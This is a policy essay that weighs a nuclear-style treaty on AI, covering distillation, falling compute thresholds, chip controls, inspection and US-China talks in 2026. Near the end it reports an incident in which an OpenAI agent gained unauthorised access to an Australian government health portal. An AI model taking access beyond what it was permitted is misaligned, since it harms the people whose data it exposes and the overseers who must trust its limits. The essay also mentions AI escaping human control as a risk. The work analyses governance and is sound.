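One likely reason companies struggle to stop distillation is that it can look like ordinary use. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily send. Distillation probably explains only part of China's progress, however. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, whereas developers often train large models on more than 10 trillion. Distillation is therefore better suited to improving a working model than to replacing the rest of its training.

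Treaties that would offer outsiders API access in return for not building frontier models have a problem, because a country can use the answers it buys as training data for its own model. Buying electricity from a neighbour's reactor, by comparison, does not teach a country how to make plutonium.

### Independent rediscovery

Developers can also work out the methods themselves. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can see from a successful product what is possible. The principles of the bomb became public too, but a country still needed the same amount of uranium or plutonium to build one, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

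Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scores 139 and took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth as many. DeepSeek may not have done this entirely alone. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. A company can combine its own research with distillation, open-weight models and stolen secrets, and outsiders struggle to tell how much each contributed.

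### How far China is behind

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the leading Chinese models between four and nine months behind the American ones. The latest, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), forecasts a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. In September a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In May CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. Developers could not have seen two of CAISI's nine tests in advance, so its estimate is less likely to be skewed by models having trained on the questions.

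The gap can look much smaller when measured in test scores. Stanford University's AI Index measured a difference of 2.7 percent between US and Chinese models in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). This can be consistent with a lag of many months, because a small difference in scores may take that long to close.

The gap also depends on the skill. When Kimi K3 appeared, it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was well behind them at cyberattacks, one of the abilities most relevant to a treaty.

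In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap may matter less for a treaty than how it would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. An American pause would also slow Chinese developers if most of their progress comes from American models, but if most of it is their own, they would keep advancing and soon overtake. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it contributes a good deal and is relatively easy to stop.

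### How fast a compute limit would have to fall

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10^26 operations because models of that size have a dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year, the limit has to fall with it:

limit after three years = 10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^24

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and MIRI's draft treaty use an older estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, based on a 2024 study. The best current estimate, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026, is that the rate is probably around tenfold a year, counting all the compute used in training. He gives an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be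 60× per Year* suggests an even faster fall in the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had.

The table applies these rates to the same limit. The last column shows how long 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take to reach the new limit. That is the largest group of H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Limit after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
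|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 50 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 15 years |
| 10 times (best estimate) | 10^23 | 5 months |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 28 hours |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 16 hours |

The best estimate is that the limit would have to fall a thousandfold in three years. By then, equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025 could produce the same dangerous ability in five months without inspectors knowing. A treaty would then need to cover much smaller groups of chips, and inspectors would have far more of them to find.

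A training limit of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen3-Max, so both would have been legal. It labels both estimates speculative.

Ho calls the evidence for his estimate shoddy, and the table may exaggerate what small groups of chips could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, both of which help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, a cap on large training runs would also slow efficiency gains, so the limit could fall more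 gradually.

Better training data is the other likely source of progress. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data explains this better than scale. Data is harder to limit than chips because it can be copied as easily as weights. MIRI's proposal to restrict research as well as compute therefore makes sense, although it would be far more intrusive than anything in the NPT.

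### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn reject the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They think AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways:

- **It has far more uses.** Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important political use of splitting the atom is the bomb. AI is useful almost everywhere, and most of its military uses are not weapons.
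- **Nobody can withhold an essential ingredient.** AI has no true equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because better algorithms can make up for worse chips and anyone can copy a trained model.
- **Its value is a matter of degree.** Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. A somewhat better AI model gives a somewhat greater advantage.

Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. In their view, controls on AI chips delay buyers but also give them a reason to develop substitutes. If open-weight models a few months behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, a country denied the newest chips can still use AI in ways that matter.

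Critics of an "IAEA for AI" think that pursuing one diverts effort from more practical work. They would rather build on institutions that manage widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for safe use and do not try to stop countries from having medicines or aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is hard to rebut for model weights but weaker for chips. It also assumes that powerful models will remain safe for a country to have. Standards for aircraft work because a crash does limited damage and investigators can learn from it. If one copy of a model could help cause a catastrophe, standards for its responsible users would not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn consider such dangers serious but uncertain, and accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage.

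### Chips as a counterpart to fissile material

Advanced chips are physical, expensive and difficult to make. Horowitz and Kahn themselves point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Uranium was also never as scarce as the contrast with AI suggests. Many countries have the ore, but most of them have lacked a plant to enrich it.

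The supply of advanced chips is still hard to control. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones in time. Nuclear exporters had the same trouble with Pakistan and South Africa, which built their own enrichment plants. But a ten-year delay was very useful for nuclear weapons because the bomb itself hardly changed. A delay is harder to sustain in AI because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

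Chips also differ from uranium because a customer can use them from another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Nuclear export controls need no such provision, because uranium must be physically delivered to the reactor it fuels. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also acted without buyers' consent, but it brought rival exporters together, while the chip rule comes from one government and targets its main rival.

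### Who decides where peaceful use ends?

Röhrlich writes that most nuclear crises were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the atom. Governments settled on lines through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the controls they could agree on even when better ones existed. She thinks critics of the nuclear comparison oversimplify this history when they say that the line is clear for nuclear technology and that AI has none.

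The NPT's history supports her. Australia had to ask when peaceful work became the manufacture of a weapon, India called its bomb test peaceful, and Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent without exceeding any limit in the treaty. The difference between having the bomb and not having it was also less clear than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, since several countries came close to building one and stopped.

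Negotiators could set a threshold for AI even if the technology has no obvious one, but keeping it useful would be harder. The IAEA's 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium has stayed useful for decades because the physics does not change, whereas a threshold for training compute might be out of date within a year.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Jane Vaynman, who developed the collusion model of the NPT with Andrew Coe, and Tristan Volpe try to explain why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that two features of a technology matter most:

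- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors have to look.
- **Integration** is how far the technology runs through a country's armed forces and economy. The further it does, the more secrets inspectors will see that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Satellites or brief visits may be enough to verify an agreement if a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart. If they are hard to tell apart but the technology is confined to a few places, governments can tolerate intrusive inspections there. Agreement is most difficult when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, because inspections that would catch cheating would also reveal too much.

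The ban on biological weapons shows the difficulty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban partly to protect companies' confidential information. The ban has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in spite of it until defectors exposed the programme.

Civilian nuclear energy is easier to inspect than frontier AI, because enrichment and reprocessing take place in a small number of plants that inspectors can visit without seeing much else. One data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an army on the same day. Verification could also create another route for theft, since an inspector who could see everything the chips were doing might be able to copy a model's weights.

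A compute limit avoids part of this problem. If a treaty prohibits every training run above a certain size, inspectors only have to establish how large a run was, not whether the model is for civilian or military use. The limit would also prohibit harmless models above that size.

### What inspectors could check

Barnett describes what governments would need to verify to enforce a limit on AI like MIRI's. Some of these things are much easier to verify than others.

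| What to verify | How inspectors could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow them from the few factories that make them | Production may spread to more factories |
| Existing chips | Gather them in monitored data centres | Smuggled chips have no records, and armed forces may refuse to declare theirs |
| What the chips are doing | Install monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use | A government might defeat it, or suspect that others have |
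| Training split among small sites | Limit the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, and look for unusual internet traffic | A skilled developer might disguise the traffic |
| Research into more efficient training | Interview the fairly small number of leading researchers | Researchers can move abroad, and AI may take over their work |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | No reliable method | Copies could be anywhere |

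If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could let inspectors see everything that ran on the chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and invite their rivals to confirm it. That would be easy to verify, but they would lose the services those chips provide.

Earlier arms control treaties offer precedents for inspecting data centres. Wasil and colleagues describe how the 1991 START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock. Under the ban on chemical weapons, inspectors can arrive with twelve hours' notice and the host may not refuse. Permanent inspectors, as under START, suit a large data centre better, because 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's upper limit in less than six hours. Companies may resist permanent inspectors beside their most valuable property, as Japanese companies once did over their nuclear plants.

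Nuclear history helps least with the last task in the table. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could go through its records and account for the enriched uranium. A government that had deleted a model could not prove it in the same way. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, since controlling one afterwards would mean watching every small group of chips that could run it.

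Governments that wait could lose the ability to restrain AI altogether. Barnett lists 15 developments that could contribute to this loss and judges how easily each could be undone. Governments can change their minds about refusing international verification, so he rates that refusal as reversible. He rates progress in training methods, and the development or release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse.

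## What the leading AI states and companies had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had announced no limits on what their companies may build.

President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, decided in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported. Donald Trump and Xi agreed on new government talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

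### The September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American government announced the results in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which contain the same two agreements on AI:

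- The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026".
- They would also create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI in general, and said China had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text used "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would be very different from a ban on AI.

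The Chinese and U.S. militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The 1963 agreement on that hotline specified even the route of the cable. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the new channel. In mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

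A closer nuclear precedent came in 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. Both knew what a nuclear explosion was, but an AI incident could be anything from a chatbot's bad advice to an agent that breaks into a power company. Officials will ignore the alerts if the threshold for sending them is too low, and the first one may come too late if it is too high.

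### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

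It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. The leaders discussed AI, but neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the official Chinese account mentioned a separate round of talks.

By Bessent's account, the main result was a pledge on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he gave two versions of it in one sentence: humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small engagement.

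The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") reports Xi as saying that the countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military pledge. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Even if they did, checking compliance would be difficult, because an outsider who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had thought about it or simply accepted the software's advice. Still, the pledge goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

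Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. He and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which steps of the 1960s have a counterpart

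In five years, the United States and the Soviet Union went from a hotline to a test ban, then to joint drafts and the Nonproliferation Treaty. On AI, the United States and China have reached only the first of these steps.

| Step in the 1960s | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | The incident channel agreed in September 2026 | Public rules on what to report and how to respond |
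| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | The pledge on military decisions, though it restricts use and not development | A legal limit, and a way to check it |
| Joint American and Soviet drafts, 1966–1967 | None | A common text on AI |
| Treaty open to all states, 1968 | None | Everything from the definitions to the benefits for other states |

The gap after the first step is unsurprising. The test ban came less than two months after the hotline, but negotiators had been working on the ban since 1958. Talks on AI began only in 2024, and the two governments had to restart them in 2026.

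AI diplomacy lacks a modest limit that each side could check for itself. The nuclear test ban was such a limit because it left out underground explosions, which were hard to verify. Advance notice of the largest training runs might be a similar first step. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could prepare for such a limit, since governments would need comparable tests before they could agree that a model was too dangerous to release.

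In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries hold a modest exchange of technical practice rather than negotiations in the style of arms control. The exchange would cover cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

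The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would probably make agreement easier, because those are the most contentious subjects. But a treaty based on the NPT would consist largely of rules on exports, published weights and access, so the talks could build trust without bringing such a treaty much closer.

### The call for a slowdown

The September summit followed weeks of alarm within the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said the company would slow its AI development as a precaution, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was also reducing the pace, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for stricter regulation of frontier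 AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council.

Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China. He also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, and warned that a slowdown might let Chinese companies pull ahead. These aims are hard to combine because China would have to help restrain AI while the United States worked to keep China behind.

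Neither government welcomed the idea at first. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters that month. At the summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents rejected calls to slow down.

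In September 2026 both sides thought the proposed AI rules were a trick, whereas only the weaker side thought this of the Baruch Plan when the United States presented it in 1946.

Their positions have since moved closer in tone, with China moving more than the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on safety while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi risks little by asking, because a country that is behind loses less from a general call for restraint. An offer to restrict China's own developers would mean more.

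### Do Washington and Beijing share an interest?

Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought that AI that escaped human control would threaten both countries, as would terrorists who used AI to plan attacks. But they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, and thought that economic and military competition made substantial cooperation unlikely in the near future. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also stressed AI's value in global competition.

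The superpowers' common interest in the 1960s, keeping the bomb away from third countries, was narrower and easier to act on. The AI danger that most alarmed people in September came from the leading companies' own models. To prevent it, two governments would have to restrain themselves, which the superpowers did not attempt in the NPT.

The United States and China might still cooperate against terrorists and criminals, who are the closest AI equivalent of new nuclear states. But each country also gains from spreading its technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, in July 2026. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and American companies want foreign customers. In this respect the two governments are more like the superpowers of the 1950s, which supplied reactors to win friends, than the same superpowers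 when they negotiated the NPT.

They could change their minds, as Washington and Moscow eventually did, but AI may not allow them as much time.

### Would a bigger American lead help?

One objection to negotiating now is that arms control works only between equals, so the United States should first widen its lead. That conclusion does not follow, since a wider lead would make the two countries less equal, but each claim should still be tested separately.

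The nuclear record gives limited support to the idea that agreements need equals:

- In 1946 the United States had a monopoly, the largest lead possible, and could not get an agreement.
- In 1967, as the superpowers were finishing the NPT, the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,000. They were unequal in numbers, but each could devastate the other and put pressure on its own allies.
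- In 1972 they agreed for the first time to limit their own long-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a counterexample, because Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. Japan came to resent the ratio, gave notice in 1934 and left two years later. States can agree to unequal limits, but those limits may not last once the weaker side thinks it can do better.

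Rough equality therefore seems to matter most when the leaders limit themselves, and less when they make rules for others, as they did in the NPT. That treaty treated its two classes of members very unequally, but its two sponsors had comparable weight. China would have to be the other sponsor of any similar AI treaty.

The better argument for a lead is that it gives a country time to be careful. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead also determines how long a country can slow down by itself before its rival catches up. If Chinese companies keep a steady pace without American help, the calculation is:

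months until China catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − American pace as a share of the Chinese pace)

Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. With that lead, American companies could stop completely for seven months, or work at half the Chinese pace for fourteen, before Chinese companies caught up. Doubling the lead would double both periods.

But it takes time to build a lead. If American companies progressed 25 percent faster than Chinese ones, they would gain one month of lead every four months, so going from seven months to fourteen would take 28 months. By then American models would have made almost three years of progress at the current Chinese pace. Anyone who fears what AI could do within that time would have sped up its development in order to negotiate about it. Chip controls could widen the gap by slowing China instead, but they also give Beijing another reason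 to distrust an American offer. The United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the dispute was still unresolved afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

A larger lead might also make Washington less willing to accept limits on itself, as Emery‑Xu and colleagues would expect. The present gap is small enough for both countries to worry about losing, which is probably a better basis for talks than a two-year American lead.

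### The countries outside the lead

Most countries have had little part in these agreements. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mainly developing ones, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

At the UN, those countries have mostly asked for help. In July 2024 the General Assembly approved by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on building AI capacity in developing countries. It called for training, technology and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. World leaders repeated that call in September 2026.

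Developing countries have put more weight on access to AI than on restraint by the leading states and companies, unlike the non-aligned states that pressed for disarmament in 1965. They expect to need AI for hospitals, farms and schools, whereas few of them needed anything that only a nuclear weapon could provide. A treaty that offered them only protection from dangerous AI would therefore probably disappoint them.

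A government that dislikes American terms can also turn to China, and China's 28 partnerships suggest that many have started to. The superpowers also competed for friends in the 1960s, but after 1966 neither would supply nuclear weapons. Unless Washington and Beijing agree on what to withhold, outsiders will have more bargaining power than Mexico had in 1967, and less reason to accept permanent limits.

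Singapore has proposed a framework convention, which would give smaller states a place in the negotiations from the start. In a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims, regular meetings and a way to add rules, then negotiate specific limits in separate protocols. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on harmful chemicals, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

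This form suits AI better than the NPT's in one respect, because governments could add or replace protocols as the technology changed without reopening the whole treaty. But a country can join the convention and refuse every protocol. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available and the United States, a major producer, wanted a deal. Trump's opposition to strong AI regulation makes a similar start unlikely for now. A convention without the United States or China could still help other countries agree on what they wanted, much as the non-aligned states did before the NPT.

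### When companies hold the technology

Trump and Xi are discussing AI models that belong to companies, whereas the warheads Rusk and Gromyko were bargaining over in 1966 belonged to their own governments. The US government could promise China a limit on training only if American law allowed it to impose that limit on American companies.

Governments also depend on companies for information. An alert through the new channel would probably have to travel like this:

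1. A developer notices that its model has done something dangerous.
2. The developer tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They warn the other government.

The first two steps can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A fast channel between Washington and Beijing would be of little use if the warning reached Washington three months late, so the channel needs laws that require developers to report incidents quickly.

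Companies can act faster than states. Amodei and Altman announced their slowdowns within a few weeks, without a treaty or inspectors. They can reverse the slowdowns just as quickly, and their competitors may not follow. A joint promise would be stronger, but an agreement between rivals to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

Government involvement does not by itself make a promise binding. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, so any signatory can abandon it without breaking the law. A new American administration abandoned the NPT's disarmament steps of 2000 in the same way.

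Companies with a commercial stake have also been closer to these negotiations than they were to the nuclear talks of the 1960s. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, attended the state dinner for Xi. Huang had also attended the Beijing summit. Governments need advice from these companies, which know more about the technology than most diplomats do. But Nvidia earns money from the chips that a treaty would restrict, and a leading developer could favour rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

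Company employees may be a useful check on both their employers and their governments. A weapons scientist who revealed secrets in the 1960s risked prison, whereas Coxon could resign from Anthropic and warn the public. Within weeks, the presidents of the two leading AI countries were discussing the subject. An AI treaty could protect people who report violations, including those working in China, where speaking out is much more dangerous.
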